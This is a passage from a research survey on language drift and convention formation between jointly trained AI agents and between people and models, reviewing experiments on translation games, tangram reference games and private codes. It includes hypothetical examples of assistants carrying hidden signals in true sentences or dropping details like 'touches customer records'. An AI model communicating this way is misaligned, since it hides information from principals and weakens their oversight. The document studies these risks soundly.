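As with the tags, neither model gains by swapping alone, so a pair that already uses both words perfectly has no reason to start. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, worked out which pairs end up swapped. Let s be the probability that the sender uses the words in their English sense, and r the probability that the receiver takes them that way. The pair succeeds when both follow English or both reverse it:

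success rate = sr + (1 − s)(1 − r).

If both learn by small steps that raise this rate, s changes in proportion to r − ½ and r in proportion to s − ½, so each party moves toward the usage the other currently favors. This pushes the sum s + r away from 1. The pair settles on English if the sum starts above 1 and on the swapped code if it starts below. For example, a receiver that starts at r = 0.7 with a sender at s = 0.2 ends up reading both words backwards, because the sum starts at 0.9.

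A full swap of this kind requires a sender that starts out wrong more often than right, which is unlikely for common words in a model that knows English. With a real vocabulary, the sender can more easily drop a word that the receiver doesn't need, or give a new meaning to a word that it hardly used before, as the pair with the customer-records code could do with its unused red tag. Neither change has to lower the reward at any point.

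### Translating through English

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game that makes drift easy to measure. One network translates a French caption into English, and a second translates that English into German. The researchers first trained both networks to translate using transcripts of TED talks, then trained them together on captions for 30,000 photographs. In this joint training, the second network learned from the correct German captions, and the first was rewarded according to the probability the second network gave the correct German after reading its English. Neither network saw the correct English captions, which the researchers kept for measuring drift.

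The full reward for the English message had three terms:

log p(German | message) + β₁ log p(message) + β₂ log p(photograph | message).

The first term is the task reward. The second is a fluency reward, which comes from a language model trained on ordinary English. The third is a visual grounding reward, which comes from an image-retrieval network and is high when the message fits the photograph. Lee and colleagues compared the task reward alone, the task reward with fluency, and all three together. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. For these results, the language model was trained on encyclopedia text.

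| Training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| None after the TED talks | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second network only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both networks, task reward alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both networks, task and fluency | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both networks, task, fluency and grounding | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Training on the task reward alone improved the German by 8 points but worsened the English by 15. Training only the second network improved the German by 6 points and left the English unchanged, so the drift added only about 2 points to the German.

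One drifted message, about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, had "teaching" in place of the man and ended with the word "table" six times in a row. The second network still wrote the German for "an older man", although it changed the jacket to a shirt. The drifted network also often left out small grammatical words. When the correct English contained "to", it produced the word 22% of the time, compared with 62% for the network trained with all three terms. Lee and colleagues suggest that the sender kept what the second network needed and lost the rest.

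The networks also changed how they used words. One sender wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 messages where the correct caption said "child", although nothing in its training data linked the two. In the examples that Lee and colleagues show, the German translation still said "Kind" (child), so a bilingual overseer who looked only at the French and the German would have seen nothing wrong.

Adding the fluency reward brought back most of the grammar but not all of the meaning. The message about the old man now read "a old man in a jacket looking on the table". The jacket's color was missing from both the message and the German translation. An English language model scored messages from agents trained for task and fluency as slightly more fluent than messages from agents also trained with grounding, yet the former were further from the correct captions. A language model scores how likely a sentence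 is, regardless of whether it fits the picture. Lee and colleagues give an extreme, invented example in which a pair of agents uses "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion.

The experiment supports this point, though not overwhelmingly. Grounding raised the English BLEU score by 2 points, and scores typically varied by 1 or 2 points among the three runs of each method. But a sentence-by-sentence comparison found a significant difference. When the language model had itself been trained on image captions, fluency alone reached 25.1 and grounding added only 1.2, perhaps because that model already favored typical caption content. BLEU also measures meaning only indirectly, by counting matching words. The reassigned words are more direct evidence. They appeared under the task reward, less often when fluency was added, and not at all in the messages the researchers examined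 from the grounded networks.

### Three kinds of drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguished three kinds of drift. In its game, a speaker network saw two cartoon scenes and described one so that a listener could pick it out. Many of the scenes showed two children, Mike and Jenny. The listener was either a person or a network that had trained with the speaker.

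- Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar. They measured it by how probable a general language model found the message.
- Semantic drift is a mismatch between a message's literal meaning and the scene, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. They measured it by how probable a captioning model found the message when it could see the scene, and by overlap with human captions.
- Pragmatic drift is a gap between what the trained listener takes from a message and what a person would. They estimated it by comparing how often each picked the right scene.

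The table shows results for pairs of similar scenes, where guessing succeeds half the time. The last two columns are log probabilities, so values closer to zero mean less drift.

| Speaker | Trained listener | Human listener | Fluency | Fit to scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the game alone, without English | 98% | 50% | – | – |
| Captioning model with no training on the game | 77% | 78% | −8.6 | −7.7 |
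| Captioning model tuned on the game | 82% | 62% | −442 | −280 |
| Same, with a penalty for leaving the original model | 79% | 69% | −11.8 | −10.8 |
| Game training mixed with captioning practice | 94% | 71% | −18.1 | −19.7 |
| Learned to choose among a frozen model's captions | 83% | 86% | −10.0 | −8.6 |

A speaker's success with its trained listener poorly predicted its success with people. The speaker that did best with its trained listener was useless to people. People did better with the captioning model, which had never played the game, than with any speaker whose English the game had altered.

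Pragmatic drift can happen even when every message is fluent and true. In a further test, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target scene. When training changed only how it chose, people picked the right scene 92% of the time and the trained listener 88%. When training could also change how both networks processed images, people's accuracy fell to 88% and the trained listener's rose to 96%. In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person had to guess, but the trained listener got it right. The two networks had given the sentence an extra meaning, perhaps about the color of the hat or the brightness of the image.

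Checking such messages for truth would not expose the code. Suppose an assistant writes "tests passed" for some correct software changes and "all tests passed" for others, and a second model merges changes with the first message at once but holds those with the second until Monday. Both sentences are accurate, and each is grounded in its agreed reading, but the choice between them carries a further signal that the principal has no reason to look for. In the cartoon game, this lowered people's performance by only four percentage points, but they lacked information that the networks shared.

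### What each remedy ties the words to

The penalty in the table lowers the reward as the speaker's word probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. It stopped the collapse into gibberish and raised human success from 62% to 69%, still below the 78% that people achieved with the untuned model.

How well such a penalty protects meaning depends on what information the original model is given. Suppose the original assistant is given the test logs and labels changes correctly as "tested" or "untested" 95% of the time, and training then pushes it to swap the labels. A language model given only the text may rate both labels equally likely, so a fluency reward based on it wouldn't discourage the swap. A penalty based on the original assistant would, because with the logs that assistant is 19 times less likely to write the swapped label than the correct one. But the same penalty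 would do little to prevent a private code like the one about Mike's hat if the original model was equally likely to write either sentence.

Another approach keeps training the model on human examples while it learns the task. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such supervised objectives as a way to guide agents toward meaningful communication. These objectives tie words to a fixed set of human examples, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give them. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tried several weights in the translation game. With a low weight, the German improved by 11.8 points but the English still drifted. With a weight fifty times as high, the English stayed stable, but the German ended up 3.6 points below the best method. The approach also depends on the examples,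 which may be few, noisy or only loosely related to the task.

The best method in that comparison was their own, seeded iterated learning. It starts with a pretrained sender and receiver, called the students, and repeats four steps:

1. Copy the students to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a limited time.
3. Have the teacher sender write messages for many situations, and briefly train the student sender to imitate them.
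4. Let the student receiver adapt to the new student sender.

A student with little time to imitate should pick up regular patterns more easily than odd habits. After most imitation phases, a language model did assign higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. In the translation game, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level.

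The pair's English never became stable enough to survive ordinary joint training, though. When Lu and colleagues switched back to it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, the English score began to fall sharply while the German kept improving. The method also has no outside check on meaning, so a sender that always wrote "punk" for "child" would be as easy to imitate as one that used both words correctly. Short teacher phases therefore help, because they give teachers little time to drift before the next imitation phase. In a simpler signaling game, long teacher phases made the results worse.

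*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same team, combined seeded iterated learning with training on human examples. The combination reduced a weakness of each method. On its own, training on human examples could collapse at a late stage, and seeded iterated learning produced models that predicted human text less well.

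Lazaridou and colleagues instead limited which parts of the system could learn. Their most successful speaker with people, in the last row of the table, learned only to choose among 20 captions from a frozen model. They also retrained four speakers with a fixed listener that had already learned from human captions. People's success rate rose with three of these speakers, in one case from 69% to 75%, and fell with the fourth from 71% to 68%. A fixed listener can't adapt to a private code, but a speaker may still learn to exploit the listener's quirks, so the quality of the listener matters.

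### Why varied tasks help

The reward can also push words to change, rather than merely allow it as in the cases so far. Jacob and colleagues trained networks on a strategy game in which an instructor picks one of 500 commands written by people, and an executor controls an army. Both began by imitating human players and then trained together to win. Because the instructor could send only these well-formed sentences, only their meaning could drift. Spearmen are slightly stronger than swordsmen under the game's usual rules, so an executor that misread "swordman" as "spearman" would tend to do better, and the meaning of "swordman" shifted more than the meanings of other units' names.

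Training on several tasks can oppose this pressure if a misreading that helps in one task hurts in another. Jacob and colleagues proved a simple version of this. A sender sees a triangle or a square and tells a receiver "push red" or "push blue". In the first task, the triangle calls for red and the square for blue. The second task reverses the colors. Each task has its own sender, but both tasks share one receiver.

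Suppose both senders start out saying "push red" for a triangle 20% of the time and "push blue" for a square 20% of the time. The first sender is then using English correctly 20% of the time, while the second is correct 80% of the time because its task is reversed. At first, their effects on the receiver cancel exactly. If the receiver starts out following English more than half the time, both senders do better by moving toward English, and both then move the receiver toward English too. Such a receiver never drifts, whatever habit the senders shared at the start. With only the first task, a receiver that started out following English 70% of the time would have ended up with the swapped code.

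This guarantee holds only if the two senders start out the same. If the first used English correctly 20% of the time and the second 40%, both would pull the receiver toward the swapped code, and under the same equations a receiver that starts at 0.7 would end up there. The model also gives each agent only one adjustable number, so it assumes that different words should lead to different acts. Jacob and colleagues leave more general games to future work.

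In the strategy game, the researchers created new tasks by changing which units beat which. One executor worked with three instructors, each using a different version of the rules. To test whether executors still understood ordinary commands, the researchers paired each executor with instructors it hadn't trained with. The instructor in the first row of the table imitates people, while those in the other rows had trained for a version of the rules that was new to the executor.

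| Rules in the test | Executor trained on one version | Same, with three times the games | Executor trained on three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.4% | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| Version D | 74.8% | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| Version E | 57.5% | 68.7% | 72.9% |
| Version F | 73.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% |

The executor in the last column won 12 to 15 percentage points more often than the one in the first, but it had also played three times as many games in total. The middle column corrects for this, and the advantage shrinks to between 1.5 and 4.2 points. Much of the apparent benefit of variety may therefore have come from more practice.

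Win rates depend on skill as well as shared meaning, so Jacob and colleagues also measured drift directly. For each type of unit, they calculated how often the executor built something else when a command named that unit, then added up these proportions. The total was 2.98 for the executor trained on one version and 1.98 for the one trained on three, so variety reduced the drift by only a third.

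Training on varied tasks protects only the distinctions that some task needs. In the earlier example, "tested" could come to mean "small" because the label affected only the decision to accept a change. If the same models also had to tell customers which changes were tested, and lost reward for getting it wrong, the label would have to track the tests again. This works only if the second job uses the same word and the same reader. If the models could send customers a separate message, they could keep "tested" for small changes and report the tests in other words.

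### New partners and replaced partners

A private code is less useful to a model that often meets new partners. Lu and colleagues describe earlier work that, for this reason, trained agents in populations to keep each agent's language close to the common one. But the common language can also drift, especially when agents join and leave the population.

In a bachelor's thesis, *Emergent Communication in Aging Populations*, Dziewoński (2025) studied this with small networks that invented codes from scratch. A sender described an object and a receiver picked it out from six, so random guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. Fixed populations of 2 to 20 agents all reached success rates above 97%. Dziewoński then took trained populations of ten and, at regular intervals, replaced the oldest agent with an untrained one.

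When replacements were infrequent, current members still understood one another more than 90% of the time. But after the population had turned over several times, the latest generation and the founders understood each other only 25% to 35% of the time. Testing only current members would have missed most of this change. Slower replacement delayed the decline, but it looked similar at every speed when Dziewoński counted generations instead of training time, so the number of replacements seemed to matter more than the amount of training between them.

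Populations kept their codes longer when young agents learned quickly and old ones slowly. They also communicated substantially better across generations, because the older agents gave newcomers a stable code to learn. The code changed before it could settle when every agent learned quickly, and newcomers couldn't pick it up in time when all of them learned slowly. Each condition had only three runs, and the agents had no human language to preserve, so the result is suggestive at most for an assistant that speaks English.

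Still, a principal who works with successive versions of an assistant resembles the older agents. The principal remembers what "tested" meant two versions ago, and may object when the assistant starts using it differently. If each new version learned mainly from messages between earlier versions and other models, nobody would be in a position to object.

### What is known about large language models

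Current models start with far better English than any network in these experiments, and developers usually train them on many tasks, both of which should help limit drift. Training that rewards only outcomes still permits it, but there is little direct evidence of what happens to ordinary words when large models learn together.

The most general result concerns single models. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) define a model's drift as the average divergence between the distribution of human text and that of the model's text, given the same prompt. They prove that a reward for correct final answers puts no upper limit on this drift, because the reward doesn't depend on what the model writes before the answer. Supervised training does limit drift, because it keeps the model close to a fixed body of text. In their third theorem, they prove that any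 limit on drift also lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

The drift measure in that last theorem counts any departure from what people would write, including correct answers where people would make mistakes. Human solutions to arithmetic problems contain mistakes, so a model that wrote plain English and made fewer and fewer mistakes would have a drift score that grew without limit. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers. The theorem therefore doesn't show that better performance requires less readable text, and in the translation game, rewards for fluency and grounding improved both the English and the German.

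The experiments used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which wrote out their working for math problems. For two of them, this working was harder for other models to follow after outcome-only training than after supervised training, and separate runs of the same model drifted in different ways. For the third, which was already fairly good at the problems, the two kinds of training made almost no difference to how easy the working was to follow.

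Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also trained language models together, using a version of the game Among Us in which crewmates discuss which of them is the imposter. A crewmate earned a reward when its message moved the other crewmates' beliefs toward the true imposter, and the crewmates also practiced naming the imposter after each message. This doubled their win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their discussions included recognizable accusations and evidence.

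Sarkar and colleagues describe their reward as grounded in the game because it depends on who the imposter really is. But this only ties the conclusion of a discussion to the facts, not the meaning of individual words. If every crewmate learned to treat "green was near the body" as a reason to vote for orange, the sentence could earn full reward whenever orange was guilty. We can't tell from win rates whether this kind of drift happened among the crewmates. The image-retrieval network in the translation game was a stricter check, since it had learned from human captions and wouldn't learn a new code along with the sender.

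Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, as it learned to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. The training included no penalty for moving away from the original model. The behaviors they found included degenerate text, switches between languages and a Napoleonic persona with royal titles. These are signs of structural drift or a change in style, but they don't show that any word changed its meaning. The study covers only two training runs, one of which improved the model's play. Few groups can afford many more runs, because the training cost about $30,000.

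*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that drift could affect concepts as well as wording. If models train together for long enough, their code and the distinctions it expresses could stabilize together, so that some messages would mark differences for which people have no concept. This mechanism is hypothetical. Lazaridou and colleagues detected pragmatic drift by giving the same messages to a trained partner and to people. None of these recent studies made that comparison with large models that had trained together.

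## Do people and language models settle on shared conventions?

Pairs of people readily settle on shared names for things that have none. Pairs of identical language models also do this in some experiments. A person and a model do much worse together, at least when they talk about unfamiliar shapes. They do better when the things they name are familiar, or when training has rewarded the model for short messages that a listener understands.

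### Naming shapes that have no name

Psychologists use a repeated reference game to study how people form conventions. Two players see the same tangrams, which are silhouettes built from the same seven geometric pieces. The director knows which silhouette is the target and describes it, and the matcher tries to pick it out. Each silhouette is the target several times. In signaling-game terms, the target is the state, the description is the signal and the matcher's choice is the act. The players already share a language, but it has no established names for the shapes.

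*TRACE* (Bingham, 2026) describes a standard collection of 83 such games, which people played with 12 tangrams over six rounds. One director described a tangram as "spy vs. spy guy walking with a flag". *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* (Zhao and Conwell, 2025) reports that people's accuracy in these games rose from 78% to 96%. Descriptions also get shorter with repetition. In an example from *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" becomes "the dinosaur".

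Psychologists call such a name a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between particular partners about how to see an object. Some researchers reserve the word "convention" for the usage of a whole community, but a pact is also a convention in the broader sense that applies to signaling games. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier research that found that meanings settle within a pair while diverging between pairs.

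Zhao and Conwell also had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, play the game in pairs. Accuracy stayed between 10% and 30%, compared with about 8% for guessing. No conventions formed, even though the directors' first descriptions seemed largely accurate and the models could see the whole conversation.

### GPT-5 with people and with itself

GPT-5 did far better, though mainly with a copy of itself. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies and mixed pairs. Each pair played five blocks of 10 rounds, discussing each of 10 tangrams once per block. The players swapped the roles of director and matcher every round, and after each choice both saw which figure the director had meant and which one the matcher had picked. The researchers recruited 168 students and kept the data of the 109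 who finished. They didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description, first to last block | Word overlap in last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | about twice the human figure |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | about 30 at the end | 0.30 |

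Word overlap measures how similar a description is to the pair's previous description of the same figure. It is the number of distinct words that appear in both descriptions, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either one.

The model pairs were right just over half the time in the first block, 86% of the time in the second and almost always by the fourth, but their descriptions barely got shorter. Jones and colleagues suggest this is because a model can refer back to any earlier description and, unlike a person, has no built-in reason to save effort.

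Pairs made up of a person and GPT-5 started about as badly as model pairs and improved slowly. People often proposed short names that GPT-5 didn't take up. Descriptions that used only a comparison, such as "the ice skater", made up 68% of descriptions in human pairs and 5% in model pairs, which mostly described geometry or combined it with a comparison. Whoever described the figures reused significantly more of a description that had worked than of one that had failed, except when GPT-5 was describing them to a person.

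A second experiment, with 142 participants, tested whether GPT-5's style was the problem. GPT-5 received a new prompt with instructions to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Messages in mixed pairs became as short as those in human pairs, and GPT-5 now reused wording that had worked. Accuracy improved slightly over the original prompt, but accuracy and word overlap both remained well below the levels in human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt were accurate, consistent and brief, so short messages did not cause the mixed pairs' poorer results.

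Jones and colleagues conclude that to form conventions, partners need similar "interpretative biases", or habits of dividing up and describing what they see. Two people share such habits, and so do two copies of one model. On this view, the ability to form conventions depends on both partners together rather than on either one alone.

This explanation fits the second experiment, but the first block is harder to reconcile with it. Two copies of GPT-5 share every bias, yet they understood each other's first descriptions hardly better than mixed pairs did, so shared biases could at most have helped them learn from feedback. The copies may also have had a shortcut. If a long description is repeated almost word for word, the matcher can look up which figure it went with last time without seeing any resemblance between them. Vaduguru and colleagues guarded against a similar shortcut in their listener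 model by showing it the images a second time in a new order. If a person rewords a description after every failure, the model has no earlier match to look up, so each misunderstanding could lead to a new wording that the model also misunderstands.

GPT-5 may also fail to see the ice skater in the tangram. Bingham gave people's first descriptions to six image-matching models, which picked the right tangram 15% to 39% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for people. But these models are much simpler than GPT-5, so this is weak evidence about GPT-5.

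A game without pictures better supports the explanation of Jones and colleagues. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025), the targets were the names of everyday objects, such as a dustpan, and directors had to describe them without using the name. People directed 200 games with GPT-4o as the matcher, without knowing it was a model. Their messages shrank to about 17 characters, their wording settled and accuracy rose. So a person and a model can form conventions when both already know the objects. These figures exclude the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their wording, apparently because they had misread the instructions, so the results somewhat overstate how well the human directors did.

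### Why another study saw pairs of models get worse

The success of the model pairs contradicts an earlier result from Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026). *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* also compared human, model and mixed pairs, but found that model pairs became less accurate with practice. The two studies used quite different tasks.

| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
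|---|---|---|
| Objects | 10 tangrams | 12 baskets, plus 4 decoys for the matcher |
| Roles | Swapped every round | Fixed |
| Conversation | One description, then a choice | Free chat |
| Answers | One figure at a time, with feedback | All 12 baskets in order, submitted together |
| Model | GPT-5, low reasoning | GPT-5.2, no reasoning |
| Accuracy of model pairs | 56% to 99% | 92% to 77% |

The basket and tangram pairs differ most in how well they did at first. When GPT-5.2 described a basket, a copy of it found the right one nine times in ten, so the pair had little need for a convention and little room to improve. The tangram pairs failed almost half the time and had much more to learn. They also found out immediately whether each description had worked, while the basket matchers submitted 12 placements at once.

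Part of the decline came from mistakes in order rather than meaning. In later rounds the directing model occasionally described the baskets in the wrong order, which players in the tangram game couldn't do because the screen marked one target at a time. The director also made errors of meaning, sometimes adding new details to a description that had already worked or describing the wrong basket.

Lack of reasoning may also have contributed. Zeng and colleagues reran the task with GPT-5.2 at three higher reasoning settings, and these pairs finished at 92%, 92% and 100%. The researchers saw no evidence of common ground, because accuracy didn't rise steadily, but pairs that start at 92% or above have little room to improve. The reruns are inconclusive, because the researchers ran each setting at most twice and one basket changes accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

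Jones and colleagues suggest that partners' roles explain the different results. When partners swap roles, each one both reads and writes descriptions, so the two may merge their wording into one set. With fixed roles, only the director's wording matters, and the matcher's own descriptions can't help stabilize it. This explanation is plausible, but the studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

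In the basket task, human pairs improved from 80% accuracy to over 90%, but pairs of a person and GPT-5.2 did not improve. When the person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other condition, although these pairs wrote far more than the others. When GPT-5.2 directed the person, accuracy started at 85% and then fell by about 15 percentage points per round. Some of the people it directed began by asking questions and then gave up.

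The human pairs' descriptions could also depend entirely on shared history. One director wrote "the one we worked hard on last time". The matcher could tell exactly which basket this meant, but someone reading only that round could not.

Zeng and colleagues also paired GPT-5.2 with other companies' models. With Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell to 50% whichever model directed. With Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy began at 25% or 33%, depending on which model directed, and ended at 8% or 63%. These results fit the idea that partners need to describe things in similar ways, though they too come from one or two runs each. All three models date from late 2025. Model pairs went from failing completely at tangrams to scoring near-perfectly within about a year, so newer models may already do better with people as well.

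### Is shared wording a shared convention?

Partners can use the same words without having learned them from each other. To test for this, Wang and colleagues compared 45 GPT-5 pairs with 42 human pairs in a tangram game with 20 pieces on the board. The models succeeded in 95% of rounds and the people in 99.8%. People's descriptions shrank to about 30% of their original number of content words, while the models' stayed at about 90%. A typical model message had 59 words, compared with 7 for a typical human message.

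The researchers then built artificial pairs by matching a round from one pair with a round from another pair that concerned the same figure at a similar stage of the game. Both sides had experience with the figure but had not played with each other. If shared wording comes from a shared history, it should mostly disappear in these artificial pairs.

In the human games, about one turn in five between real partners contained shared wording, and the odds of such a turn were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both real and artificial pairs. Two copies that had never played together described a figure in much the same terms as two that had.

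The test shows that this kind of overlap isn't evidence of a convention between models, since some overlap is almost certain when messages run to nearly 60 words. It doesn't show that models can't form a convention, because the sessions gave GPT-5 few chances to develop a shorthand. A session ended as soon as a model revealed the target's label, so model pairs mentioned each figure fewer than two times on average, compared with about four for people. Wang and colleagues reply that people shorten their descriptions by the second mention. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the rise from 56% to 99% is the better evidence of learning, because it shows that copies without a shared history understood each other poorly.

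Long descriptions are easier for an overseer to check because they are grounded in ordinary language and don't depend on a pair's shared history. GPT-5 described one figure as a "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch", which anyone can compare with the picture. A human pair's name for another figure, "the batman", may mean nothing to someone who missed the earlier rounds. But people may still fail to understand a long description, as happened in mixed pairs in both earlier studies.

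*A model of rational interlocutors* cites an analysis of everyday typed conversations in which users' words and style moved toward those of one company's models, at a rate broadly similar to that between people. The users may have formed conventions with a particular assistant or just picked up a general style. A comparison like the one Wang and colleagues made would help distinguish these explanations.

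Models can also overestimate what partners share. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested whether models could tell from a dialogue between two people with different maps whether both understood an expression the same way. Some models, most clearly Qwen3-VL-8B, treated an expression as already agreed on if it could refer to the same thing on both maps. They relied more on the maps than on how the conversation had gone. An assistant with this habit might treat a shorthand as accepted when its principal had merely not objected.

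### Training models to be brief and understood

Models tend to be better at following a shorthand than at producing one. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski and colleagues found that models got much better at picking out targets over a game when they could see relevant earlier rounds. Two methods therefore focus on training models to produce shorthand.

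Hua and colleagues trained a language model to shorten repeated mentions. They searched 2,000 television scripts for places where a character mentions something and later refers to it in fewer words, and used these to build about 21,000 pairs of alternatives. Roughly half the pairs taught the model to prefer the short later mention to a repeat of the long first one. The rest taught it to prefer the long version for a first mention, since a shorthand is useless until the partner knows what it stands for. The model also learned to write a marker before each repeated mention.

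After training, two small open models played the game with everyday objects. Over six repetitions, Gemma 2 shortened its messages by 26% and Llama 3.1 by 14%, and accuracy rose as the messages shrank. Without the training, models often wrote longer messages as the game went on. The matcher was GPT-4o-mini, though, so the results don't show whether people would have understood the shorthand.

Vaduguru and colleagues instead trained a speaker model, based on Gemma 3, on whether its descriptions worked, and tested the approach with people. The speaker played repeated games with a listener model, using four images at a time. In each round, the speaker wrote four descriptions, and the listener guessed a target from each. The researchers then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest successful description to any that was longer or had failed.

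This training teaches the speaker to shorten its messages over time, even though it never compares one round with another. If "the dancer" fails in the first round but "the dancer leaning left with one leg up" works, training favors the longer description. By the fourth round the listener has learned which figure that is, so "the dancer" works too, and training favors it because it is shorter. The speaker learns to write only as much as the listener needs given the earlier rounds.

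Sixty-five people then played as listeners with photographs and 60 with tangrams. Over a game, messages about photographs became 41% shorter, while people's success rose by about 15%. Messages about tangrams became 29% shorter, and success rose by 27%. The reward had to include both success and brevity. When the speaker was trained only for success, its messages grew 7% longer. When it was trained only for brevity, a simulated listener's guesses were close to chance.

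The games with people are the important test, because the speaker and listener models could have settled on a brief code that nobody else understood. Two features of the training probably helped prevent this. The listener had learned from human descriptions and didn't change while the speaker trained, much like the frozen readers that limit language drift. The tangram speaker had also first learned from people's descriptions of tangrams, because the original model couldn't describe them distinctly, so it started with something like the human way of seeing that GPT-5 may have lacked. The method is still one-sided, since the model always speaks and the person always listens.

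Shorter messages also leave things out. In one game, the speaker stopped mentioning the kites in a photograph because another photograph showed kites too, which is sensible when the only aim is to pick the right picture. In the software-review example, the same reward could teach an assistant to drop "but it touches customer records" whenever the principal would make the same decision without it, leaving a message that is true but tells the principal less. Vaduguru and colleagues raise a similar concern about a model that recommends a product in a few words by withholding important information.

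### Inventing a language together

Tangram players can fall back on English. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) removed that option by giving people and the model Llama 3 70B an artificial language with words for 27 items that varied in shape, color and number. Players first learned random labels, such as "watopo", for 15 of the items. Then, for four rounds, they took turns typing a label while the other player chose among four items. They could change the labels as they played.

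The study compared 15 human pairs, 15 model pairs and 15 mixed pairs. Human pairs improved from 52% to 80%. Mixed pairs succeeded about 66% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing but below the other two groups. Model pairs coordinated from the first round and then stopped improving. People soon replaced most of what they had learned, and some invented systems of their own, such as "pufepufe" for two green shapes.

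The model pairs tended to reuse labels. Only 62% of their labels were unique, equivalent to about 17 labels for 27 items, compared with 84%, or about 23 labels, for human pairs. This reuse, called partial pooling, carries little penalty in the game. If one label covers two of the 15 items in play, and the three wrong options are drawn at random from the other 14, the second item with that label appears in only 3 rounds out of 14 on average. The listener still guesses correctly in half of those rounds, so the shared label works about 89% of the time.

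Mixed pairs produced vocabularies more like those of human pairs, with more distinct and shorter labels. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model adapted to people's preferences more than people adapted to the model's. The human partner seems to have reduced the pooling of several items under one label, even though mixed pairs understood each other least often. A vocabulary can therefore have distinct labels for items before both partners have learned to use them reliably.

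### When models outnumber people

People may be the ones who adapt when most of their partners are models. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied groups of 24 that described a single tangram for 40 rounds. In each round, randomly paired partners wrote descriptions separately, then saw each other's wording and a similarity score. The researchers replaced between an eighth and three quarters of the people with agents running Qwen2.5-VL.

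In groups with three agents, the final descriptions were 8% more similar than in an all-human group. Similarity fell by 23% when agents made up a third of the group and by 15% when they made up half. With 18 agents and six people, similarity was slightly above the all-human level, but the group had settled on the agents' way of describing the figure. Groups with three agents used words like "rabbit" and "sit", while those with 18 agents used "triangle" and "square". People in the groups with 18 agents also reported less agreement with the final description.

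People were less willing to adopt wording from a partner they took for an AI when agents made up half the group or less, but not when agents were the large majority. These thresholds may not carry over to other groups, because a weaker version of the model disrupted agreement much less, and the analysis of the smallest share of agents covers only three agents, which suggests a single group per condition.

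This game is a poor test of whether the shared description is grounded, because it rewards similar wording and never requires anyone to find the figure among others. Two partners who both wrote "triangles and a square" would get a perfect similarity score, but every tangram consists of the same seven pieces, so that description fits all of them. "A sitting rabbit" fits far fewer, so a matcher would have some chance of finding the right one.

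## How can anyone tell what a learned message means?

To find out what a learned message means, an outsider has to compare messages with the situations that produce them and the actions that follow. A message that varies with the situation carries information, but the receiver may not use it. The outsider can check by changing the message and seeing whether the receiver acts differently. Even a message that passes both tests may not stand for anything a person would recognize, and researchers have trained networks that communicate almost perfectly with such codes.

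### Does the message depend on anything?

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, use the term positive signaling for messages that are statistically related to what the sender observes or does. Mutual information measures this, as it did for the colored tags. When the messages concern the sender's own next act, the measure is called speaker consistency:

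SC = Σ p(a, m) log₂ [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))],

where m is the message, a is the sender's next act, and the sum runs over every combination of the two. Suppose an assistant announces "merging" or "waiting" equally often and then does what it announced 90% of the time. Its speaker consistency is 0.53 bits out of a possible 1.

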